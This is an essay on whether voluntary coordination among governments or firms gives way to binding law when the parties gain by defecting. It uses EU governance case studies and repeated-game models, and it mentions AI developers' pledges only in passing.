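# Does voluntary coordination give way to binding rules when the parties gain by defecting?

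## The hypothesis and the terms it uses

Governments, companies or neighbours that need to act together can rely on promises or on law. Soft coordination is joint action through non-binding targets, pledges, codes of practice, peer review or published comparisons, with no legal penalty for defecting. Command-and-control rules are binding public rules that prescribe conduct, backed by inspection and penalties. Around 2000, a school of legal and political scholars known as new governance argued that policy had relied too heavily on commands. They favoured flexible, participatory and often non-binding regulation, and they and their critics have disagreed ever since about where it fails.

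One hypothesis is that soft coordination tends to work badly where each party gains by defecting, or where the parties disagree over who should bear the cost, and that when it visibly fails, governments usually bring back binding rules. Suppose ten factories on a river promise to stop dumping waste. Each saves money by dumping at night, and the owners of the old plants think the owners of the new ones should pay for the cleaning equipment. The factories break the promise, dead fish float past the town, and the legislature passes a law with inspectors and fines.

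The hypothesis combines ideas from different authors. Héritier (2002), in *New Modes of Governance in Europe*, observed that governments prefer vague targets where their goals conflict and each is tempted to leave the effort to others. Schneiberg and Bartley (2008), in *Organizations, Regulation, and Economic Behavior*, a review of research on regulation, suggested that soft schemes that fail on their own terms "might create platforms for more effective hard enforcement". They were discussing codes of conduct for factory labour. AI developers, who have made voluntary pledges since 2023, are a newer case of voluntary coordination.

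### Four steps, and what would count against each

The hypothesis is a chain, and it can break at any of four places.

1. Conflict of interest. At least one party gains by breaking ranks, or the parties disagree over the division of costs. An observer can often check this before anyone signs anything. If the parties lose nothing by keeping the promise, or would have done the same without it, the case falls outside the hypothesis.

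2. Failure of soft coordination. Parties with such a conflict promise little, or promise much and do not deliver. The evidence against this step would be a scheme with no penalties, and no threat of legislation, whose members still behave better than similar firms that never joined. The comparison with outsiders matters, because pollution (say) may fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the pledge.

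3. Visibility. People with the power to demand or pass a law learn of the failure. Schneiberg and Bartley describe how a nuclear accident, or published findings about unsafe cars, can open hearings and press coverage to outsiders who normally have little access. Laws that arrive just as often after hidden failures as after public ones would count against this step. Voluntary schemes can also conceal their own weakness: where there is little pressure to take part in a private rating programme, only the firms that expect good marks will join.

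4. Binding response. Legislators or regulators answer the failure with binding rules. A run of well-publicised failures that led to nothing, or to another round of pledges, would be evidence against it. So would exposure that works by itself. When a California law made restaurants post their hygiene grades in the window, those graded C or below in particular improved, with diners rather than new hygiene rules applying the pressure.

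Companies that fail to keep a private agreement can also ask for a law themselves. On one account of American railroad regulation, which Schneiberg and Bartley review and other historians dispute, the railroads could not stop each other from undercutting agreed prices, so they sought the federal regulation that began in 1887. The order of events is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis unless someone also shows who asked for the law and why.

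The full chain of steps is also less likely than any single step. If each later step followed the one before it 70% of the time, only about a third of all conflicts of interest would end in binding rules. The hypothesis could therefore describe a real tendency and still predict individual cases poorly.

### Between a pledge and a command

The European Union has examples of both extremes. Its member governments set shared targets for shortening hospital waiting lists and agreed to publish waiting times in their national systems. This is soft coordination, because a government that misses a target suffers embarrassment at worst. The EU's older directives on drinking water are command and control. According to Trubek and Trubek's *New Governance & Legal Regulation*, member states must write the detailed rules of a directive of this classic type into national law and enforce them. The European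 Commission monitors the states and can take those that fall behind to the European Court of Justice.

Two arrangements lie between voluntary coordination and binding rules. In self-regulation, private bodies write and run the rules without the intervention of political authorities. For example, a private organisation certifies that products carrying the UL mark, a safety label that dates from the early twentieth century, meet a set standard. In co-regulation, industry and public authorities write or apply the rules jointly, usually within a statute. European employers and trade unions negotiated the terms of parental leave in 1995, and the member governments then adopted the agreement as a directive, which made it binding on employers who had taken no part in the negotiations. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, add an intermediate form, "regulated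 self-regulation", in which private actors make the rules within a framework set by legislation.

Softness is a matter of degree. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopt a scale from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who ask how precise a rule is, how far it obliges, and whether a third party such as a court has authority to interpret it. A rule can be soft on one of these measures and hard on another, as when a treaty obliges its members but is too vague for anyone to break, or when a voluntary code is precise but not binding.

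### What new governance reacted to and what it promised

New governance began as a criticism of command-and-control regulation. Lobel (2004), in *The Renew Deal*, traces the American form of this regulation to the New Deal of the 1930s, which concentrated power in national agencies and trusted their professional experts to make the best decisions. Outside participation seemed dangerous because interested parties might capture the agency. Lobel lists the problems with this design: it applies one rule to firms in very different circumstances, sends information up to a small group of officials and decisions back down, and breeds distrust and conflict between regulator and regulated. The term "command-and-control" came from critics. Short (2007), in *Governing Without Commands or Controls*, found that it does not appear in a law review article about regulation until 1980, decades after the practices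 it describes, and that it has become shorthand for everything wrong with the regulatory state.

In place of this, the school promised flexibility, better expertise, wider participation and speed. Trubek and Trubek argue that the people closest to a problem often know best how to solve it and that knowledge keeps changing, so legislators should set a broad framework and let those people work out rules that are easy to revise. Non-binding measures also avoid the slow legislative process. American drug regulators had already moved this way. Lobel reports that in the mid-1990s the Food and Drug Administration issued half as many regulations as in the 1970s and 1980s, and five times as many guidance documents. Few in the school wanted to abolish law. Wisconsin's "Green Tier" programme, for example, relaxes normal enforcement for companies that agree to exceed the legal standard using their own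 methods, but keeps the ordinary rules as the default. Some critics still saw the school's approach as covert deregulation. Lobel, who is sympathetic, hoped that collaboration would turn win-lose contests into situations where everyone wins, and much of the case for soft coordination depends on how often that is possible.

### Three games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets us state that question precisely. For example, two companies, A and B, are developing the same risky product. Each can either restrain itself, by working more slowly and doing more safety testing, or race. The numbers are payoffs, A's first and B's second, and higher is better.

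| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all would do better if all cooperated. The company that gets 5 is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining itself. Schneiberg and Bartley judge that free riding and opportunism often prevailed in Responsible Care, the voluntary safety programme that the chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster of 1984.

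A promise to restrain doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty for racing does. Racing is worth 2 points more than restraint when the rival restrains and 1 point more when the rival races, so an expected fine of more than 2 points makes restraint the better choice in either case. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, the fine itself has to exceed 4 points. With an expected fine of only 1.5 points, each company prefers to race if the other restrains and to restrain if the other races, so one races and the other restrains. When the same companies face this choice repeatedly, fear of retaliation can partly replace a fine.

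Now suppose the companies only have to choose between two designs for a plug, X and Y. Neither cares which, as long as both choose the same one.

| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses X** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a coordination game, in which each party wants to do what the others do. Once both have settled on X, a company's payoff drops from 2 to 0 if it switches alone. The agreement needs no inspectors, and a published recommendation is enough to bring it about. Soft coordination should do well here, but we learn little about the hypothesis when it does, because the parties had no reason to defect.

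In a second version of the example, the only difference is that A has already built its factory around X and B has built its own around Y. Both companies still want a common standard.

| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses X** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend a holiday together but disagree on whether to go to the mountains or the beach. It is the simplest form of distributional conflict, which is disagreement over how to divide the costs and gains of cooperation. Both companies do better with either standard than with none, so one side's gain does not have to be the other's loss.

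### Enforcement and bargaining

Shaffer and Pollack stress how different the last game is from the prisoners' dilemma. Once the companies settle on a standard, neither gains by cheating. If they choose X, B does worse than A but still has no wish to leave, because it would lose its 1 point by leaving alone. The trouble comes earlier, while each holds out for its own standard and both get nothing. Inspectors can't solve that problem, but a bargain can. A might give B half a point to accept X, which leaves them with 1.5 each. Power can also settle the matter. If A moves first and floods the market with X plugs, B's best reply is to follow. In the prisoners' dilemma, by contrast, the companies can easily agree on the goal, but it is hard to stop either of them from defecting afterwards.

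Real disputes usually contain both problems. The prisoners' dilemma table allows only one kind of cooperation, an equal restraint worth 3 to each company. In practice the companies would have to decide how much each slows down, and a deal worth 4 to A and 2 to B is also better for both than a race. James Fearon, a political scientist whose model Shaffer and Pollack take up, therefore treats cooperation as a two-stage game in which the parties bargain over terms and then enforce them.

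If the parties expect to deal with one another for many years, enforcement becomes easier because a cheat has more to lose. But bargaining becomes harder, because the parties will have to live with the terms for longer and so have more reason to hold out for better ones. Shaffer and Pollack infer that binding agreements may make bargaining more difficult, while soft instruments may make it easier but weaken enforcement.

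That inference is hard to reconcile with one half of the hypothesis. If soft instruments make it easier to reach terms, they should do comparatively well in distributional conflicts, where a statute that fixes the division of costs for a generation might be harder to agree on than a pledge. The most likely reply is that soft instruments often get the parties to sign by leaving the division of costs open, and the quarrel returns as soon as somebody asks who has to do what. If so, a prisoners' dilemma should produce clear promises that are then broken, while distributional conflict should produce vague promises, which are hard to break, or no agreement at all. A penalty can remedy broken promises, but it doesn't settle who bears the costs unless the legislature also imposes a division of them.

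### The shadow of hierarchy

Many voluntary schemes operate under the shadow of hierarchy, which is the standing possibility that government will legislate or intervene if a scheme fails. Héritier and Lehmkuhl use the term for inducements as well as threats, and they point out that a firm's response to a threat depends on how likely it thinks legislators are to act, and in what way. In the table for the prisoners' dilemma, for example, a company gains 2 points by breaking a mutual restraint. If a breach might provoke a law that would leave the company 10 points worse off, the company will keep its word as long as it thinks the chance of that law is above one in five.

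The parental-leave agreement shows how the threat of law can work in a friendly setting. Employers and unions who negotiate at the European level know that the Commission can propose legislation without their consent if they fail to agree, and Trubek and Trubek suggest that this may lead them to settlements they would not otherwise have considered. Such cases are hard to count for or against the hypothesis, because the voluntary scheme succeeds but the parties were never free to defect without consequences. A fair test of whether soft coordination fails under a conflict of interest needs cases in which there was no threat of law, or one so faint that nobody believed it.

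## Studies of European Union policy

The European Union offers something close to such a test. Around 2000 its member governments began to coordinate their policies on employment, pensions and poverty, fields they had long kept to themselves and in which the EU had little power to legislate. A government that ignored the common targets therefore had little reason to fear a European law. In environmental policy the EU had passed binding laws since at least the 1980s, so companies that made voluntary promises there knew that breaking them might lead to legislation. A general weakness of the evidence is that most of the studies trace how governments and companies reached an agreement, and few measure whether anyone then behaved differently.

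### The open method of coordination

The EU's best-known instrument of soft coordination is the open method of coordination. It got its name at a summit in Lisbon in March 2000, but the EU's employment strategy of 1997 had already set the pattern. Schäfer (2006), in *Resolving Deadlock*, and Héritier describe an annual cycle:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes common guidelines, with indicators for measuring progress. The member governments adopt them, usually after changing them.
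2. Each government writes a national action plan that explains how it will pursue the guidelines. It chooses its own means.
3. Governments report on what they have done, and the Commission and officials from the other countries examine the reports. This is the peer review.
4. The Commission and the ministers publish a report that compares the countries, sometimes with a ranking.
5. The heads of government review the results and revise the guidelines, and the cycle starts again. The ministers can also address recommendations to a particular country.

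No step includes a fine or a court. Supporters expected a government with poor results to improve out of shame or because it saw that a neighbour's policy worked better. The EU sometimes also funded special measures. Ireland showed the limits of shame in February 2001, when the ministers used a related procedure for economic policy to recommend that it change a budget they thought would fuel inflation. The Irish finance minister replied that he had no intention of changing his policy. The EU's economic commissioner expected Ireland to give way in the end but had no way to force it.

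The Commission liked the method because it gave the EU a role in fields where governments resisted European laws, and governments liked it because they kept control. The European Parliament, which votes on laws but not on such guidelines, was more sceptical.

The method also offered a way around what the political scientist Fritz Scharpf calls the joint-decision trap. Eberlein and Kerwer (2002) set out his reasoning in *Theorising the New Modes of European Union Governance*. EU decisions usually need near-unanimity, so states that would lose from a law can block it. Rich and poor members can agree on product standards, such as safety requirements for toys, because buyers value a safer toy more. Production standards, such as costly rules on working conditions, raise a toy's price without improving it, and poor countries that accepted them would lose their advantage over rich ones. Meanwhile,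 competition for business pushes each country to lower its own standards. Non-binding targets at least gave governments a way to work together when they could not pass a law.

### Few measures and vague targets

The new methods attracted a lot of attention but made up a small part of what the EU did. Héritier counted 926 official measures in a news agency's monthly summaries from January 2000 to July 2001. Of these, 99 (about 11%) fitted her definition of new modes of governance, which covers published targets, voluntary accords and codes of practice. Most of the 99 concerned social or environmental policy. About half were incomplete, meaning that a European body set a target and invited applications for project money, or only issued a recommendation. The count gives a minor recommendation the same weight as a major law, as Héritier acknowledges, so it does not measure how much the new methods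 mattered.

Her account of how governments set the targets bears more directly on the hypothesis. The Commission wanted a scoreboard with precise objectives so that it could check progress on social policy regularly. The governments did not, and the employment goals they agreed at Lisbon included "lifelong learning" and "modernizing social protection", which no government could clearly fail to meet. The same dispute had arisen in 1997, when the Commission urged governments to accept numerical targets for employment policy, as the EU already had for public deficits and debt. According to Schäfer, it could not overcome their resistance. This is the pattern to expect from a distributional conflict.

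Drawing on Scharpf, Héritier judged that governments learned from each other mainly on minor points, among countries with similar welfare systems, or on problems where everyone stood to gain. They were much less willing to learn when the question was who should contribute how much. Governments could simply list what they were already doing in their national action plans. As a counterexample, Héritier found that some governments whose pension reforms had stalled at home welcomed the Commission's comparisons, because outside pressure could help them overcome domestic resistance. But those governments already wanted the reforms, so they had no wish to defect.

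Employment policy may not involve free riding. Schäfer cites an argument by Andrew Moravcsik and Kalypso Nicolaïdis that national labour-market policies do no harm across borders, which would make the EU's employment chapter largely symbolic. If they are right, a government that neglects its unemployed mainly hurts its own voters. We could then learn something about policy disagreements from the weakness of the open method in this field, but very little about prisoners' dilemmas.

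### Voluntary accords on a leash

Companies, employers and unions that coordinated voluntarily usually faced a real possibility of legislation. Héritier wrote that these private actors were moving around "on a leash". In one of her examples, the Commission invited companies to write their own codes on working conditions, particularly child labour, with legislation to follow if they did not. Carmakers preparing an accord on making cars safer for pedestrians faced the same prospect. Airlines had failed for over a decade to agree on modern limits to flying hours, and the European Parliament gave them a deadline after which it would try to impose limits.

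Employers and unions negotiated for nine months over the working conditions of temporary staff. The unions wanted agencies to treat temporary workers like full-time employees, while the employers would accept only minimum standards. The deadline passed without an agreement, and the social affairs commissioner promised "firm action", meaning a law.

These cases support the second step of the hypothesis, since the parties often made no progress without outside pressure. The cases are weaker evidence on what happens after an agreement. Héritier said that her sources did not allow a systematic assessment of how well the new modes worked. The later studies that Héritier and Lehmkuhl collected go a little further, but they define performance as the decisions taken and the first measures to implement them, and leave out lasting changes in behaviour.

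Burkard Eberlein found that the Florence Energy Forum, where regulators, companies and officials discussed the European electricity market, produced workable guidelines on technical matters. It was less successful in disputes over who would gain and who would pay, and the Commission kept the threat of legislation in reserve to break deadlocks. Stijn Smismans found that talks between European employers and unions depended heavily on this kind of threat, known as the "shadow of hierarchy", and produced rather little without it.

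### Paper and plastic

*New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) distinguishes starting a voluntary scheme from keeping it going. It examines self-regulation in the European paper industry and in the industry that makes PVC, a common plastic. Both industries had technical knowledge about recycling that officials lacked.

The threat of new legislation led PVC producers to start their scheme, and the threat that existing legislation would become stricter led paper producers to start theirs. Campaigns by non-governmental organisations mattered only for PVC. Disagreement within the Commission weakened both threats. Its environment department preferred legislation while its enterprise department favoured self-regulation, which gave companies reason to doubt that the Commission would act.

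Once the schemes were running, the government neither monitored them strictly nor penalised failure. Héritier and Lehmkuhl report that the plastic scheme was ineffective as a result, while in paper strong market incentives made up for the lack of supervision. Presumably mills had commercial reasons to use recovered paper whether or not they had promised to. If so, the paper industry's conflict of interest was weak, and its success is weak evidence that soft coordination can survive a strong one. The contrast fits the hypothesis well, since the scheme whose members had less reason to keep their promises did badly without supervision. Still, it rests on two industries, which also differed in other ways.

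Héritier's 2002 paper discusses free riding and redistribution but does not mention the prisoners' dilemma. Héritier and Eckert (2009) addressed the dilemma explicitly in *Self-Regulation by Associations*, again drawing on research into environmental self-regulation by industry associations. They concluded that private actors "lack powerful sanctioning tools" for dealing with prisoners' dilemmas. An association can deal with them only in part, and only as far as it controls and penalises free riders among its members.

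They also found that associations handle redistributive problems with adaptable contracts and payments to compensate the losers. This contradicts half of the hypothesis that soft coordination fails in both kinds of conflict. It is consistent with the theoretical point that soft instruments make bargaining easier and enforcement harder.

The energy forum seems to show the opposite, since it struggled with distributive disputes in particular. The difference may lie in who was bargaining. An industry association can move money between firms that share an interest in avoiding legislation. Eberlein's forum dealt with national energy markets in a politicised setting, where a concession could become a public defeat. If this explanation is right, parties can manage distributional conflict when they can pay each other and few people are watching. No study here tested this explanation directly.

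### Learning together

Some scholars think the absence of penalties is a strength. Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel proposed a theory called democratic experimentalism, which Eberlein and Kerwer apply to the open method. Under this theory, local bodies try different solutions to the same problem, such as how to run a school or police a neighbourhood. A central council collects the results and makes the best current practice the standard for everyone, updating it as somebody finds a better one. A firm whose process becomes the standard gains an advantage over its competitors, so firms have a reason to improve beyond the legal minimum.

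Sabel later took the idea beyond the EU in *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013), which describes international arrangements that rely on continual revision and open participation. According to Jonathan Zeitlin, whose work on the employment strategy Schäfer cites as typical of the literature, governments chose soft coordination because it let them deliberate and compare their policies.

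This account works best when the parties do not know how to solve a problem. Suppose ten governments want to reduce long-term unemployment, and one of them finds a training scheme that works. The others have good reason to copy it. But learning doesn't help much if a party already knows what to do and gains by leaving it to others. Critics of the theory raised a similar objection. Theodore Lowi thought it ludicrous to expect such a regime to be as effective as intervention by a central state, and Cass Sunstein, who was more sympathetic, thought it would need ordinary law behind it.

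Some scholars of EU committees reply that discussion changes what the parties want, because national officials who must justify their positions to one another gradually take account of the harm their policies do abroad. Eberlein and Kerwer doubt that this explains one prominent example, the tightening of European food safety rules after the cattle disease BSE. They attribute it mainly to events outside the committees: scientists suggested that the disease could spread to humans, consumers stopped buying beef, Germany banned British beef on its own, and the press covered it all. The public crisis led to stricter rules when expert discussion had not, which supports the part of the hypothesis that concerns visibility.

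Trubek and Trubek, writing about social policy in 2005, thought that policymakers often did not have to choose between soft and hard law. National welfare systems differ so much that a single rule would fit few of them, but non-binding targets can work alongside binding law. One of Héritier's cases, a measure on ship safety, combines the two approaches. The Commission proposed to publish a blacklist of ships, updated every six months, and to ban from EU ports any ship that inspectors had detained twice in two years. The published list might shame shipowners, and it would also identify the ships to be banned.

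### Soft law as a way to agree to disagree

Armin Schäfer, a political scientist, argues that governments choose soft law mainly when they can't agree on anything substantial and don't want negotiations to collapse. He rejects the argument that they choose it because their countries differ, for two reasons. First, the EU's economic guidelines already gave governments quite specific advice on their labour markets, much like that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body that advises mostly rich countries. Second, a law can bind governments to a goal while leaving them free to choose the means, so diversity alone does not explain why they refused to commit themselves.

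His evidence is a history of three organisations. When twenty governments negotiated the founding of the OECD in 1960, they disagreed about whether its rules should be binding, whether it should deal with trade, and whether it should be European or Atlantic. They could all accept a regular review of each other's economic policies. In the 1970s the members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) quarrelled over exchange rates, which France wanted to fix and the United States wanted to leave to the market. France had asked for a "system of stable exchange rates". The final text instead referred to a "stable system of exchange rates", which committed nobody to fixing rates, and gave the IMF the task of monitoring its members' policies.

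The EU's employment strategy came about in a similar way. Conservative governments accepted non-binding goals in 1994 partly to fend off more ambitious plans. By 1997 elections had brought the left to power in Britain and France, but the new governments disagreed about labour markets, and many feared that the EU would get the credit for reducing unemployment. Supporters could claim that employment was now in the treaty, and opponents had made sure that the commitments could not be enforced. Schäfer writes that soft law lets governments "agree to disagree".

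The European Payments Union, which settled trade debts between Western European countries, had leverage that these reviews lacked. When West Germany had a balance-of-payments crisis in 1950, the Union sent two experts, made recommendations and questioned German officials, much as the OECD and the EU would later do with their members. But its board could also grant short-term credit, so Germany had more than its reputation at stake. The IMF has the same leverage only over members that need its loans, and Schäfer describes it as fairly toothless with the rest.

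Schäfer and the learning theorists are partly answering different questions. Schäfer accepts that governments may adopt a procedure to escape a deadlock and still learn from it later. He chose his three cases because they all ended in soft law, so they don't show how often disagreement leads to soft law and how often talks fail. But they suggest a problem with any comparison between soft and binding rules. If governments use soft law only for disputes they could not settle by legislation, it will have a poor record even if nothing else would have worked better.

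### When the same conflict blocks the law

The fourth step of the hypothesis, the binding response, looks less secure if Schäfer is right. A disagreement strong enough to prevent a binding rule at the outset may remain after the soft scheme has failed, so even a failure obvious to everyone could lead only to another round of guidelines.

Schäfer notes that, in a standard theory of delegation, governments hand power to an independent enforcer when they expect each other to cheat but largely agree on policy, as in a prisoners' dilemma. If the two racing companies in the earlier example were governments with a veto, each would vote for a rule that restrained them both.

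Suppose that A is a rich country and B a poor one that attracts factories with its low standards. Without a common rule, A gets a payoff of 1 and B gets 3. With a strict rule, A gets 4 and B gets 2. The rule would raise the total from 4 to 6, but B would veto it. A could buy B's consent by paying it 1.5, which would leave A with 2.5 and B with 3.5. Without such a payment, or a voting system that lets a majority overrule B, the rule fails, as a voluntary scheme would, because B is better off without it.

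A sympathetic majority of governments seems to help produce binding rules but not to guarantee them. Schäfer (2004), in *Beyond the Community Method*, compares employment policy with monetary policy, where the EU did adopt binding rules. When governments negotiated the currency union in 1991, only two of the twelve member states had left-wing governments. The centre-right majority wanted stable prices, and finance ministers and central bankers had already agreed on how to achieve them. The governments created an independent central bank and set limits on public borrowing. By the Lisbon summit of 2000 the centre-left governed eleven countries, but these governments extended soft coordination to new fields and made none of it binding. Schäfer suggests that governments had learned from experience which instruments reduced their control.

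Legislation can take years after negotiations fail. Talks between employers and unions over temporary workers had failed by the spring of 2001, and the Commission was ready to legislate, but the EU did not adopt a directive on temporary agency work until 2008.

Binding rules can also follow a voluntary scheme that did not clearly fail. In the late 1990s the Commission set up voluntary freight corridors across Europe, partly to learn how competition between railways might work. It then pushed for binding rights of access to the tracks. Eberlein and Kerwer found this surprising, because the experiment had mostly improved cooperation between the existing state railways and had given the Commission little evidence for going further. They think the Commission may have wanted binding rules all along and used the voluntary stage to build support. Judged only by the order of events, this case would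 seem to confirm the hypothesis.

Even a believable threat of law can do harm when the parties disagree about the terms. Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied an attempt to agree on a standard shipping container for use within Europe. International containers waste space when loaded with European pallets, and transport companies were using many incompatible alternatives. In 1997 a committee of mostly firms that combine road and rail transport agreed on the outlines of two new designs. The longer one would hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 in the comparable international container. Shipping companies would have preferred narrower units, though Meyer expected the new designs to benefit them too in the long run.

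In 2003 the Commission proposed to make the designs official European standards. Their use would remain voluntary, but it hinted at further legislation if companies did not adopt them. Rumours spread that the Commission would favour the new containers with tax breaks or eventually ban the old ones. The industry took the threat seriously, and the voluntary process, which had been making progress, began to fail. Meyer argues that the threat opened a technical negotiation to political dispute. Companies had been able to ignore a design they disliked, but now that it might become compulsory, those that had stayed away had good reason to fight it.

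## Game-theory models of voluntary agreements

The threat of legislation seems to have helped European employers and unions agree on parental leave, but it seems to have wrecked the talks on shipping containers. Neither case shows what the same parties would have done without that threat. In a model, we can work out when parties would keep an agreement that nobody enforces, then add the threat of legislation and compare the results.

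### When a promise can hold by itself

If the two companies in the earlier example choose only once between restraint and racing, both race. But companies usually face such choices repeatedly, and one that races this year may find its rival racing next year. Whether that prospect is enough to keep a promise depends on four payoffs:

- T, the temptation, is what a company gets by racing while its rival restrains (5 in the example).
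- R, the reward, is what each gets when both restrain (3).
- P, the punishment, is what each gets when both race (1).
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what a company gets by restraining while its rival races (0).

Whether cooperation can last also depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. It is low if companies are impatient or the game may soon end. A company that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, and thinks it has an 80% chance of still being in the market then, has a δ of 0.72.

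Suppose both companies follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: restrain until the other races, then race forever. A company that keeps its word gets R in every round, which adds up to R + δR + δ²R and so on, or R/(1 − δ). A company that breaks its word gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

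The numerator is the gain from one round of cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus the loss in each later round. With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. When δ is 0.6, keeping the promise is worth 7.5 and breaking it is worth 6.5. When δ is 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and breaking it is worth about 5.7.

A voluntary agreement can therefore survive a conflict of interest if the parties are patient and expect to keep meeting, because fear of retaliation can deter defection as a fine would. The second step of the hypothesis, the failure of soft coordination, applies only where this condition does not hold.

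Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each company expects the other to race whatever happens, its best reply is still to race. The table shows the total payoffs at a δ of 0.6 when each company picks a rule for the whole game.

| | B follows grim trigger | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows grim trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6.5 |
| **A always races** | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

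Repetition has turned the prisoners' dilemma into a stag hunt, a game that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is best for both, but a hunter who doubts his partner goes after the hare. If A thinks that B is equally likely to follow either rule, both of A's rules are worth 4.5 at 0.6, so A does better by trusting an unknown rival only above that point. The threshold is higher than 0.5 because A risks getting the sucker's payoff in the first round. Laboratory subjects behave in roughly this way. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of experiments, concludes that most people cooperate only when cooperation is a safe choice despite doubts about the other player.

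A published pledge can therefore be useful even without penalties, because it gives each company some reason to expect restraint from the other. It does not help companies below the threshold.

### More companies, slow detection and a decisive prize

Adding companies raises the threshold. Suppose that n companies restrain themselves and share a profit of 12 equally. A company that defects takes the whole 12 for one round, after which competition wipes out everyone's profit. Then T is 12, R is 12/n and P is 0, so the threshold is 1 − 1/n. It is 0.5 for two companies, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. An agreement among ten also needs all ten to be patient enough. If each has a 90% chance of being patient enough, independently of the others, the chance that they all are is only about 35%. Retaliation is also less precise in a group, because members who start racing to punish one defector also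 hurt those who kept their word.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If the others need k rounds to notice cheating and respond, the cheat collects T for k rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the original payoffs, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 when detection takes two rounds and to 0.84 when it takes four. The company with a δ of 0.72 would keep the agreement if its rival noticed cheating within two rounds and break it if the rival needed three. A promise that outsiders can check, such as one to publish test results, should therefore last longer than one about work inside a laboratory.

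Voluntary restraint is hardest to sustain when defecting can win a prize that ends the game. Suppose a company that races alone wins the market permanently, a prize worth W, so nobody can retaliate. Let R be each company's payoff per round when all show restraint, and δ the weight it gives to the next round's payoff relative to the current one's. Restraint is then worthwhile only if R/(1 − δ) is at least W, which means δ must be at least 1 − R/W. If R is 3, the threshold is 0.9 for a prize of 30 and 0.99 for a prize of 300. Some models of a race to build advanced AI include such a prize.

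A known end date also undermines a voluntary agreement. Neither party fears retaliation in the last round, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round back to the first. The philosopher David Hume described a short version, in which two neighbours could help each other with harvests that ripen a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help once his neighbour's corn is in, so he refuses to help today, and both lose part of their crop. This result depends on everybody knowing the end date, however, and uncertainty about it can be enough to prevent the collapse.

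### A long future and a hard bargain

The condition so far assumes a single form of restraint, worth 3 to each company. Under an unequal deal worth 4 to A and 2 to B, A would keep its word at any δ above 0.25, since (5 − 4)/(5 − 1) is 0.25, but B would need a δ of 0.75. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) finds the same pattern in a more general model, in which a more lopsided deal gives the disadvantaged party more reason to break it. A weak party tolerates worse terms because it has more to lose from a race. If a race would leave B with a payoff of −1 instead of 1, B would keep the same deal at a δ of only 0.5.

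In Fearon's model, two states must settle on one of two agreements before they can start cooperating. Each prefers a different one, though both would rather have either than none. They hold out until one concedes, and go without the benefits of cooperation while they wait. They then play a repeated prisoners' dilemma under the chosen agreement.

The model also shows how much harder a long future makes the bargaining. A patient party loses little by waiting, and whenever the states do not settle at once, the average wait is

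D / (r × (G₁ + G₂)).

D is how much more a state gains each year from the better deal than from the worse one. G₁ and G₂ are what the two states would gain each year by accepting their worse deals instead of having none, and r is the yearly rate at which they discount the future. In Fearon's example, D is 1, G₁ and G₂ are both 5, and r is 10%. The average wait is then one year, and the states agree within a year about 63% of the time. If r is 5% instead, the average wait doubles and the chance of agreement within a year drops to about 39%. As r approaches zero, the expected wait grows without limit.

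An institution that discourages cheating by committing the parties to decades of dealings can also delay agreement on how to divide the gains. In Fearon's comparison, central banks that agree to prop up a currency for a limited time have little reason to spend that time haggling, while states that write rules for the foreseeable future have more.

Parties who expect that nobody could detect cheating have no reason to hold out for good terms. Fearon expects them to talk about monitoring, sign something vague for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. This makes it harder to test the second step by counting broken promises. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that states promise only as much as they think they can enforce, so a good record of compliance may reflect modest promises. Fearon found the same selection bias in research on negotiations. Studies of economic summits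 reported little fear of cheating and a lot of quarrelling over who should bear the burden, but scholars mostly study talks in which the parties already thought enforcement was possible.

The EU's employment goals may be vague because governments disagreed about who should do what, or because they saw no way to hold each other to precise commitments.

The model's weakest assumption is that only two deals are possible, whereas real negotiators can compromise between them. Fearon concedes that theory gives no clear answer in that case. With full information, the parties should agree at once, but if each hides how badly it needs a deal, one side may still stall to prove that it can wait.

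### The threat of a law

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a polluting firm that can either sign a voluntary agreement or risk legislation. If the firm would do nothing without an agreement or a law, it will accept an agreement that costs up to the probability of a law times the law's cost to the firm. For example, if a law would cost the firm 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, refusing costs the firm 40 on average. It will therefore sign an agreement that costs 35 and reject one that costs 45.

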